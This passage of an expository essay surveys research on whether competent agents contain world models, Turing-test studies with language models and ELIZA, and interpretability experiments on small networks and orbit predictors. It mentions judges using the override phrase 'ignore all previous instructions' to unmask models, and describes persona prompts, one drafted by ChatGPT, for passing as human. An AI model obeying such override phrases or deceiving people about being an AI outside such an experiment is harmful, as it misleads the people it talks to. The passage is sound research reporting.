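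The switching point is less exact for an imperfect agent. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may choose the less likely goal as long as that goal is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch only at 6, 7 or 8.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gets the same information from simpler goals. In the lever example, the experimenter could ask the robot to choose between failure on a single pull (30%) and three openings in a row (34%), then between the same failure and four openings in a row (24%). A perfect agent that chooses three openings over the failure, but the failure over four openings, must be acting on a probability between 0.68 and 0.72 that a pull opens.

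Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never randomises. Cifuentes drops this assumption but must require a failure rate below 50%. An agent allowed to fail more often could flip a coin whenever it faced two goals like these, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. Even if every state looks the same to such an agent, its policy must still contain a model of how the states change. This holds because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. The proof therefore depends on how well the agent calculates which goal is likelier, and hardly at all on how skilfully it moves. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, instead recover a model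 of what the agent will observe, assuming experimenters can reset the agent and question it again.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose the robot has two levers and only has to open the door with its next action. It needs to know which lever is better, but not whether the levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one, put no limit on any individual probability. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

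When a language model's only action is to add a token to a text, the environment in the theorem's sense is the text, and the action's only effect is that the token appears. A model of that environment is trivial, and it is not a model of the chemistry or history that the text is about. The theorem implies more about an agent that runs programs, uses websites or controls a robot, where actions have uncertain results and a task can take many steps.

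### Extracting models from agents that break the assumptions

No tester can check every goal, and real agents fail some goals completely. Richens and colleagues therefore tried a simplified version of their procedure on agents that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover, because every one of them failed completely at some goals. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount.

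The procedure still worked. The average error was 0.171 for the least experienced agents on goals of depth 10, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents on goals of depth 200 or more. Doing well on average seems to be what matters in practice, and a tester can estimate average performance from a sample.

But these agents all had explicit world models. They estimated the environment's probabilities from experience and used the estimates to plan. The extraction procedure had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model the agent already has. It doesn't test whether an agent built without a model acquires one anyway, which was the point in dispute with Brooks. Most of the remaining error also seems to have come from the agents' own mistaken estimates, since for agents with 500 steps of experience, increasing the depth from 10 to 600 reduced the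 error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

### Competence in pieces

The theorem requires the same failure rate on every goal up to depth *n*. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no imperfect agent can maintain that rate as the goals get deeper. Suppose an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to succeed in fetching a cup. If the goal is to fetch the cup 100 times, returning to the start each time, the agent is only 37% as likely to succeed (0.99^100). With 230 repetitions, the figure is below 10%.

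The proof assumes that the agent handles each repetition of the task as it would if the task were given only once. An agent could do better on the long goal than on the short one, but that would be strange. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent with a very high failure rate must have a highly accurate model if it maintains that rate over long enough goals. If Lu and colleagues are right, hardly any real agent will maintain its failure rate over goals that long.

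Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular outcome of a particular action in a particular state. For each number *r*, a tester asks the agent to choose between exactly *r* and exactly *r* + 1 successes in *m* attempts. Each choice puts an upper or lower limit on the probability that a competent agent could be acting on. If the true probability lies within all the limits, the tester certifies the transition, and the estimate recovered from the agent's choices satisfies

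error ≤ 1 ÷ [2(*m* + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δ*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 2δ),

for failure rates below 50%. With 50 attempts, which correspond to a depth of 101, a failure rate of 10% and a true probability of 50%, this gives 0.044 instead of 0.075. In the paper's experiments with 100 attempts and a failure rate of 1%, the new bound exceeded the actual average error by 0.0035, compared with 0.0531 for the bound of Richens and colleagues.

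The certified part of the model was small. With a failure rate of 10% and 100 attempts, 29.2% of the tested transitions passed, but only 7.3% did with a failure rate of 1%.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a 625-cell maze. They put a key and a door where the agent's route ran mostly through certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they put a pen and paper in a largely uncertified region, the agent kept walking into walls. They chose these positions after seeing which transitions were certified, so the maze is more of an illustration than an independent test.

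To certify an agent, the tester must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it. Testers can therefore use certification only to audit what an agent has learned about a familiar environment. Lu and colleagues also show that when an agent fails, one can always construct a different environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so we can't tell from the failures alone whether the agent has a wrong model or has the right one and plans badly.

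Success at a thousand varied tasks therefore shows only that an agent has information about the steps those tasks depend on. Its information about everything else could be wrong or missing, and nobody would find out until a task depended on it.

### Would a lookup table contain a world model?

The procedure extracts the model from the agent's policy, which pairs situations with actions. If a table like the one in Block's machine has the same policy as a program that plans ahead, both give the same answers to every question, and the experimenter extracts the same model from each. By Richens and colleagues' definition, the table therefore contains a world model.

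Some of this is a matter of terminology. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that people use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. But the theorem applies equally to Block's table, so a reader who thinks the table is unintelligent can't treat the theorem as proof that competent agents are intelligent.

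The obvious reply is that the table would be too big, as the essay *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* says of machine learning models. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Even a world with two states and two actions allows 4^5, or 1,024, different courses of events over five steps. A goal can be to bring about any one of a chosen set of these, so there are 2^1,024 possible goals, or about 10^308. That is far more than the 10^200 bits that Shieber generously allowed for the whole universe.

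This reply works against a table that covers every goal, but the proof uses very few goals. The environment in the experiments had 20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states, which makes 2,000 probabilities to estimate. With 50 attempts for each, the experimenter asks roughly 100,000 questions. Each answer is one of two first moves, so a table of them would fit in about 12 kilobytes. After looking up its first move, the machine could wander at random, as Cifuentes showed. It would still achieve all the goals in the proof as well as any agent could, and an experimenter could extract an accurate world model from it.

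So the theorem doesn't exclude memorisation. It guarantees that the system contains the information, but not that the system organises it in any particular way, which is what the structure claim is about. Excluding a lookup table requires both the argument about storage and evidence that the agent succeeds at far more goals than anyone could have listed for it.

### Information that an agent contains and information that it uses

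Richens and colleagues write that their theorem establishes that a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and they decline to say what the agent knows about its environment. They do maintain that an agent can't be trained to be general without learning a world model. They also infer that the model must be in the activations of any capable neural network, since the activations determine what the network does. The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" describes the proof better than "need", which suggests that the agent relies on the model to act.

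A sceptic can object that the experimenter builds the model and the agent only supplies the data. If someone could say, for any two pairs of towns, which pair is farther apart, a listener could draw a fairly accurate map from the answers. That wouldn't show that the speaker had a map in mind.

The best reply is that the experimenter extracts the information entirely from the agent's choices, so the agent must use it at least in the minimal sense that it affects those choices. If the lever opened the door 30% of the time instead of 70%, a competent agent would switch at 3 instead of 7. The information therefore can't sit in the system without influencing anything the agent does.

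But a table's entries also affect what it does. A planner differs from a table in that all its choices draw on the same estimate. Suppose the lever wears out and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. A table of answers about 50 pulls now has about 20 wrong entries, and someone has to correct each one. A planner corrects one number, and all its choices about the lever change, including choices about goals nobody has given it yet.

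The two systems can have identical policies before the lever wears out, so no procedure that uses only a fixed policy can tell them apart. Watching how they adapt helps. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one, because the agent needs to know what causes what. Even so, a large enough table could list a separate response for every possible history, including those in which the lever wears out. Altering the stored estimate itself would give more direct, mechanistic evidence.

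## Human judgement: what people can tell from a machine's answers

In the theorems, success is a matter of fact, because the door either opens often enough or it doesn't, but in a conversation somebody has to judge whether a reply is good. The argument from output to intelligence requires that person to recognise good answers and to be right about what those answers indicate.

People can mistake a bad answer for a good one. Rapaport searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI-written summary above the results described an actor and comedian who was also a professor of technology policy. Rapaport was impressed until he learned that the summary had combined two men with the same name. Software can check some output, such as computer programs, but most conversation has no set of correct answers to check against.

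### The imitation game as an experiment

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He argued that answering the question from the way people normally use the words would turn it into an opinion poll, which he called absurd. In the game, a man and a woman type answers to an interrogator in another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator identify them correctly. Then a machine takes the man's place.

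Turing's criterion for passing was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often with a machine playing as in the original game between a man and a woman. The original game serves as a control because it measures how often interrogators go wrong when there is no machine to find. People often quote Turing's statement that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was his prediction for about the year 2000, not his criterion.

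Many later tests dropped the comparison and had each judge talk to a single partner. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran five-minute conversations of this kind. Judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but they took real humans for humans only 67% of the time. In a much larger game, reported in *Who are you?*, over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. They correctly identified their partner in 68% of all games and in 60% of those against bots.

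Turing expected judgements of intelligence to depend partly on the judge. Rapaport quotes his 1948 remark that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out the rules it followed, did not. In 1952 Turing specified that the jury should not be experts on machines.

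### ELIZA

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed how little a program needs in order to impress people. ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist that Block had in mind when he wrote of a "bag of tricks", works by rules that Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, sets out:

1. The program scans the user's sentence for key words. These have ranks, and in Block's example "father" outranks "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a reply about fathers.
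2. The key word triggers a rule that splits the sentence into pieces.
3. A matching rule builds a reply from the pieces, turning "me" into "you" and "my" into "your".
4. If there is no key word, the program goes back to something the user said earlier that contained "my", or prints a stock remark.

In the sample conversation in Weizenbaum's paper, the user complains that men are all alike, and the program prints "In what way". After another complaint, it prints a request for a specific example. When the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", the program drops "Well", changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

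The character a program plays can make it much more convincing. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* explains that Weizenbaum modelled ELIZA on the kind of therapist who reflects a patient's statements back as questions. Such a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about its subject. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

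A program can give a valuable reply without understanding it. Rapaport describes a conversation in which a user typed to ELIZA as if he were Hamlet. Towards the end, ELIZA repeated an earlier comment, and the chance pairing of the two sentences gave the user a new idea about the play. The reply was useful to him, but he would have been wrong to credit the program with the idea.

### Too generous and too strict

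Block admits that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore what it can do. But he worries that a more complex and equally mindless program could fool almost anyone, which is one reason he took the judge out of the behaviourist's definition of intelligence.

He also thinks judges can be too strict. An intelligent machine might have a "machinish style" that a good judge would spot every time, so it would fail Turing's test even if nothing was wrong with its thinking.

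An obvious remedy is to ask judges whether each party is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which one is the machine. Block replies that a judge could still mark the machine down for its style. The remedy also makes Turing's test circular as a definition, because "intelligent" would mean "what judges call intelligent", and the judges would already need to know what the word meant.

Circularity is a problem only for the claim about meaning. Judges' verdicts can still be evidence, as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence of measles, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the judges are wrong. Shieber, for example, assumes in his argument from sampled conversations that someone can tell which replies are sensible.

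### Error rates for judges

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Jones and Bergen measured how often judges pick the wrong party when they can compare a person and a machine directly. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with the person and the machine on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and the median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

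The machines were three language models and a version of ELIZA. Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In the "persona" condition, they also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this character after trying five sets of instructions on seven models.

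The researchers later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants from Prolific and 396 games. They used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | – |
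| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | – |

Judges who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. The actual judges picked ELIZA much less often than that, so they were paying some attention. They picked GPT-4.5 with a persona significantly more than half the time in both groups, so they found it more convincing than the real people it was up against. These models pass the test in its usual form.

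The lower rows are better evidence of what the test measures. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games overall with a persona and 36% without one. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so a paragraph about slang doubled its score without adding anything to what it had learned. Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. That seems a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it doesn't justify inferring intelligence from the score.

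Across both groups, judges picked ELIZA as the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o 21%. Because these rates are nearly equal, a verdict of "human" doesn't help distinguish a modern language model from sixty-year-old rules for rearranging sentences, even though GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't.

### What the judges went by

Jones and Bergen classified the judges' questions and the reasons for their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included the kind of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined. The most common reasons concerned linguistic style (27%), such as typos, and the flow of the conversation (23%), and many judges said they just had a feeling.

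Some of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't fit their idea of an AI system. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." So at least part of ELIZA's 23% came from a mistaken theory about machines rather than gullibility of the sort Block described.

The judges who identified the machines often did so for reasons that had little to do with ability. Accuracy was highest when judges typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. These tricks may work, or the people who try them may be better judges anyway. One of the most reliable reasons judges gave for picking a witness as human was that it had made an error or didn't know something any AI should know, so answering too well can reveal that a witness is a machine.

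This is a stronger form of Block's worry about strictness, because judges can count competence itself against a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The paper adds that the test measures only judges' idea of humanlikeness. If it measured actual humanlikeness, no machine could score as more human than humans.

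But the paper also argues that simple tricks can't explain a pass. Each game is a comparison with a real person, so a model that wins half its games must seem more human than half of its opponents. On this argument, tricks may stop a machine from being caught but can't by themselves make it win. This doesn't follow if the judges share a mistaken belief that some trait is a sign of being human, because a machine with that trait will then beat real people who lack it. Still, slang probably wouldn't have been enough for ELIZA to pass. The passes do show that a system needs to follow a conversation fairly well before its style can help it win.

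### A test in Finnish

Judges in a study from Finland had this kind of mistaken idea. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They preregistered the prediction that judges would do better than chance.

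Thirty-six people completed the experiment in May 2026. Each judge sent written questions to another participant and to the model, saw both answers side by side, and had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were undecided.

The model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set, which was that judges' accuracy should not differ significantly from chance. That criterion is lenient with 36 games, because the margin of error is wide enough to include judges who are right about two times in three. The model's instructions also gave it some help by telling it how long the human's answer was.

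The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. In 23 cases a judge cited colloquial language, always as a sign of a human author. Two of those judgements were correct, fifteen were wrong and six were undecided. In one game the judge asked both parties what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The model answered in loose spoken Finnish with a missing comma, and told the child not to stress about what others think. The human recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge cited the loose Finnish and mistook the model for the human.

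Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games of this kind, in which people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to. A human outsider who has picked up a group's way of talking has usually spent years among its members, so the talk is good evidence of everything else that comes with those years, but this inference doesn't hold for a language model. Pavlick's point about exam scores applies here too, because the judges were relying on what they knew about people. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

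The Finnish study also bears on Bergen's remark that models can appear humanlike but may not be able to work out what that would take. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT, asked it to suggest instructions for its own character, and used what it wrote. ChatGPT wrote that the aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to be credible as an ordinary person. It recommended forgetting details and dodging some questions, and warned against understanding everything too quickly. A model that can write this has a good idea of what judges look for, which is arguably better evidence of intelligence than passing the test.

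### More time, more expertise, more questions

Judges in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games still couldn't reliably pick out the language models, even though they exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the short games. They did catch ELIZA 83% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers had to tell human group discussions on social media from generated ones. They picked the human discussion 61% of the time and seemed to find very short discussions hardest.

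People who knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, didn't reliably do better in any of Jones and Bergen's experiments either. But the researchers didn't recruit experts, pay for correct verdicts, or let anyone practise with feedback, and any of these might change the result.

A judge could also ask the machine to explain itself. Turing imagined asking a machine why its sonnet had "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and getting the reply that a spring day wouldn't scan. Rapaport doubts that this is enough. He discusses a case in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós. It answered that Vera is a feminine name. That is a sensible reason, but the model could have produced the same sentence whether or not the name had affected its choice of pronoun, so a judge has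 to assess the explanation like any other output. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected also sometimes invent fluent explanations for actions whose real cause they can't know.

### Does it matter what the system really is?

Rapaport concludes that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a system to be intelligent. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest. The winner is the cook whose dish these judges preferred, and a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down an excellent dish that contains it. Cooking has no independent standard for their verdict to match, and he thinks intelligence has none either, apart from a vague comparison with human beings. We don't examine people's neurons before we call them intelligent. If a system's output satisfies a demanding judge, whatever happens inside it was sufficient.

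He distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and notice nothing wrong, from incredulous judges, who know what intelligence involves and probe for what is missing. He thinks language models have passed with the general public but failed with incredulous judges, and that we should all lean towards incredulity because the models' answers aren't yet trustworthy.

His evidence about the public is that people ask the models for advice and accept what they get, much as they would from a human expert. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because drivers also follow a satnav's directions without forming any opinion about its mind.

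There is also a tension in what he asks of the incredulous judge. Rapaport says that how a system produces its output is irrelevant to the verdict. Yet his list of what language models lack includes several items that no judge could find in the output. He grants that models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, then objects that they don't do so with a reasoning module or a belief-revision module. He grants that they can answer a wide range of questions, but not on the basis of a model of the world. These are claims about internal structure, and he needs them because the output alone no longer supports the verdict he wants. Other items on the list concern behaviour and have simply aged. He wrote in January 2026 that there was no evidence that language models could make plans of their own to carry out, which models working as agents now do routinely. (He did warn that the list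 might go out of date.)

Rapaport mentions "anthropectomy", a word from research on animals for wrongly denying that an animal has some human property. A judge who requires a machine to have a reasoning module before calling it intelligent risks making the same mistake. That judge would also reject Block's Martians if their brains didn't contain one.

Block's argument about gullibility, made 45 years earlier, is still a good reply to the view that intelligence depends on how a judge sees it. Suppose a judge thinks ELIZA is intelligent on Monday, then reads its rules on Tuesday and decides it isn't. The program hasn't changed, so anyone who says the judge was wrong on Monday is making a claim about the program itself.

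Rapaport could accept this, because his main concern is practical. He wants people to check what a machine tells them, as they should check what other people tell them, and finding the second David Alan Grier required no theory of intelligence. But users often have nothing to check an answer against, or would need longer to check it than to do the work themselves. They then have to decide whether a system that got the last hundred answers right will get this one right too, which depends on whether it memorised those hundred or worked them out.

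## Controlled experiments on small networks

Researchers have a better chance of finding out how a network arrives at its answers when the network is small. They can train it on a task whose rule they already know, then look at every intermediate value, or change the weights and see what happens. In such experiments, researchers have found networks that give the same answers by very different means. The difference tends to show when someone alters a network or trains it on a new task.

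### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes in one pixel's horizontal coordinate, vertical coordinate and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture.

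Layers of simple units connect the input to the output, and each unit computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. That number depends on the pixel, so a researcher can plot it at every pixel to get an intermediate image that shows what the unit contributes. For example, a unit that computes a bell-shaped curve centred on the middle of the picture has the same value at equal distances to the left and right, so its image is symmetrical.

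The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site made the next batch by randomly changing the networks that drew the parents. Some changes altered a weight, and others added a unit or a connection. The site set no target, and visitors could start from pictures that others had published. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th rounds, and they looked like a face before any of them looked like a skull.

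To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to copy the skull, using the standard training method, gradient descent. This method repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. After 100,000 adjustments, the copy looked the same as the original.

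The two networks' intermediate images differed. In the evolved network, a symmetrical pattern appears in the early layers and persists to the end, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the images are irregular patchworks of fine detail that don't resemble a skull, and the left and right halves match only in the final picture.

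Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing one weight alters how far the mouth opens and changing another makes the skull wink, but the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tested smeared or broke up the picture in ways that matched no feature of a skull. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple; for example, changing one weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem.

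The evolved network has a *unified factored representation*. It is unified because the network represents each regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, once and reuses it. It is factored because separate parts of the network control features that can vary separately, such as the mouth and the eyes. The trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It computes the two halves of the skull separately, although they are nearly the same, and any change to one part of the picture disturbs other parts too.

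The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but with each feature spread over many units, which would hide the order from anyone looking at units one by one. To check this, Kumar and colleagues combined the units of each layer into new ones that capture most of the variation, and plotted those. They also changed whole groups of weights at once in random directions. The trained network looked slightly tidier in the new plots, but its skull still lost its shape when the weights were changed, while the evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways.

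The weight test favours the evolved network, however. Picbreeder made new pictures by changing weights at random, and visitors were more likely to breed from networks whose offspring still produced recognisable pictures. The skull network therefore descends from many generations selected for passing this test, whereas the copy was trained by gradient descent, which does not select for this. Kumar and colleagues also expect the evolved network to be better at learning new pictures, which is plausible, but they infer this from the weight changes rather than from retraining both networks.

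### What one picture can stand for

Kumar and colleagues call the network trained to reproduce the skull image an "imposter" and suggest that a language model might be one too, giving good answers to everything while being a mess inside. The comparison is closer than it first seems, because the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. The network is competent across its entire domain, which nobody could ever check for a language model.

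But the picture has only 65,536 pixels, and the copy trained on all of them. It never had to handle a pixel it hadn't seen, so nothing in its training rewarded it for finding the symmetry. A language model regularly receives prompts that were not in its training text, and it can't store a separate answer for each, as Shieber's argument about storage shows. Its training therefore favors general methods in a way that the skull network's did not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work train one network on two skulls, then four, then trillions, to see whether it eventually represents what skulls have in common.

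Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder either. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran Picbreeder's own evolutionary method with a fixed target picture instead of people choosing pictures. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target contributes more to the disorder than the choice of method. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connection density. The role of human taste is less clear. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) re-ran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures, but it aimed to recreate the original conditions, not the quality of the original representations.

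### Rewarding order

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and changed what it rewards. (Two of the four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull study.) They added a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, to watch the first one while it trains. In the version closest to the Picbreeder work, training goes like this:

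1. The organizer takes the intermediate image of each unit in the first network, squeezes it into two numbers and tries to rebuild it from them. It can do this fairly well for a regular pattern and badly for an irregular one.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the first network to reduce two errors at once, its own drawing error and the organizer's rebuilding error.
3. The organizer then trains on only the quarter of each image that it rebuilt best. If it trained on everything, it would get better at rebuilding irregular patterns, and the first network would have less reason to get rid of them.

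When Sheppard and colleagues trained a network on Picbreeder's butterfly with an organizer, more of its intermediate images were symmetrical, and some showed recognisable parts of the butterfly. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the two networks they illustrate drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than a network trained without an organizer. One of the two also contained many near-duplicate units, which Kumar and colleagues define as a sign of fracture. The organizer therefore seems to have made the network more regular without fully unifying it.

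These are all judgements by eye, and a tidy network isn't necessarily more capable. Sheppard and colleagues also tried the organizer on arithmetic, where they could measure its effect. Those results are easier to follow after an account of how small networks learn arithmetic.

### A model that predicts orbits

The skull networks had only one job, but physics offers a way to test whether a network trained for one job has learned something it can use for another. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to far more than planets. Under this law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

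Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It had 109 million weights, about as many as a small language model from 2019.

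The model predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that always repeats the last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out what produced these predictions, Vafa and colleagues invented the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from a few examples in one way rather than another. A physicist with a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will guess that it depends on things like mass, distance and speed. If the orbit model contains Newtonian mechanics, it should favour the same guesses when it learns something new from a few examples.

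The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler case from the same study. A counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and a network reads sequences of moves: left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both leave the counter on the second square. The experimenter labels each square 0 or 1 at random, briefly trains the network on 100 labelled sequences, and tests it on others. A network that represents the counter's position should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square. The experimenter repeats this with 100 different sets of labels and computes two scores, each ranging from 0 for uninformative answers to 1 for perfect performance. One measures whether the network treats sequences with the same end point alike, and the other measures whether it tells different end points apart. The second score is necessary because a network that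 gave every sequence the same label would score 1 on the first.

After the same training, a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, both continued the sequences with only legal moves. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same squares alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. This difference was not visible in their outputs.

For the orbit model, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The model did badly after the brief training, often making similar predictions for very different physical situations and different predictions for similar ones.

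### The wrong laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues next trained the model to predict force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system's planets and asked it to fill in the rest. It predicted both the strength and the direction of the force poorly.

They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and tested it on 1,000 others. A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. To allow for this, they included two true force values from each test system in the training data. Within each system, the model then had to account only for distance.

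Finally, they looked for the law behind the model's predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five random samples of test points, which they call galaxies, and got five different laws.

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| True law | *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 ÷ sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 ÷ (1 ÷ *r* + *m*₂) |
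| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ *m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ *m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. Three of the five laws don't involve distance. Probably the model's predictions follow no simple law, and the search found different accidental patterns in each sample. A search like this always returns some formula, so we shouldn't conclude from these results that the model stores the laws.

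As a check, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that makes each prediction from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from the program's predictions in all five samples. This shows that their method can find the law, but the program's task was easier than the transformer's, because the transformer had to infer everything from positions. Another experiment used pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the masses do affect the paths. A transformer still produced a wrong law, in which force falls off exponentially with distance.

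The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's full path and the force at ten points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the numbers for the other 440 points. Most of the results were poor, although Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models may have failed partly because they did not identify the numbers as forces.

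### Replies to the orbit study

Several groups returned to the orbit model in 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed its failure to learn gravity to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word. The network starts training without any information about which intervals are neighbours, so it has to learn that interval 3,000 is closer to 3,001 than to 6,000. From the finished model's stored codes for these words, the researchers could recover the true coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that without a good map of space, the model can't calculate distance, which it needs to calculate gravity.

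They therefore trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, with a little random noise added so that the networks learned to recover from their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. A network that sees only two positions can estimate the next one from

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

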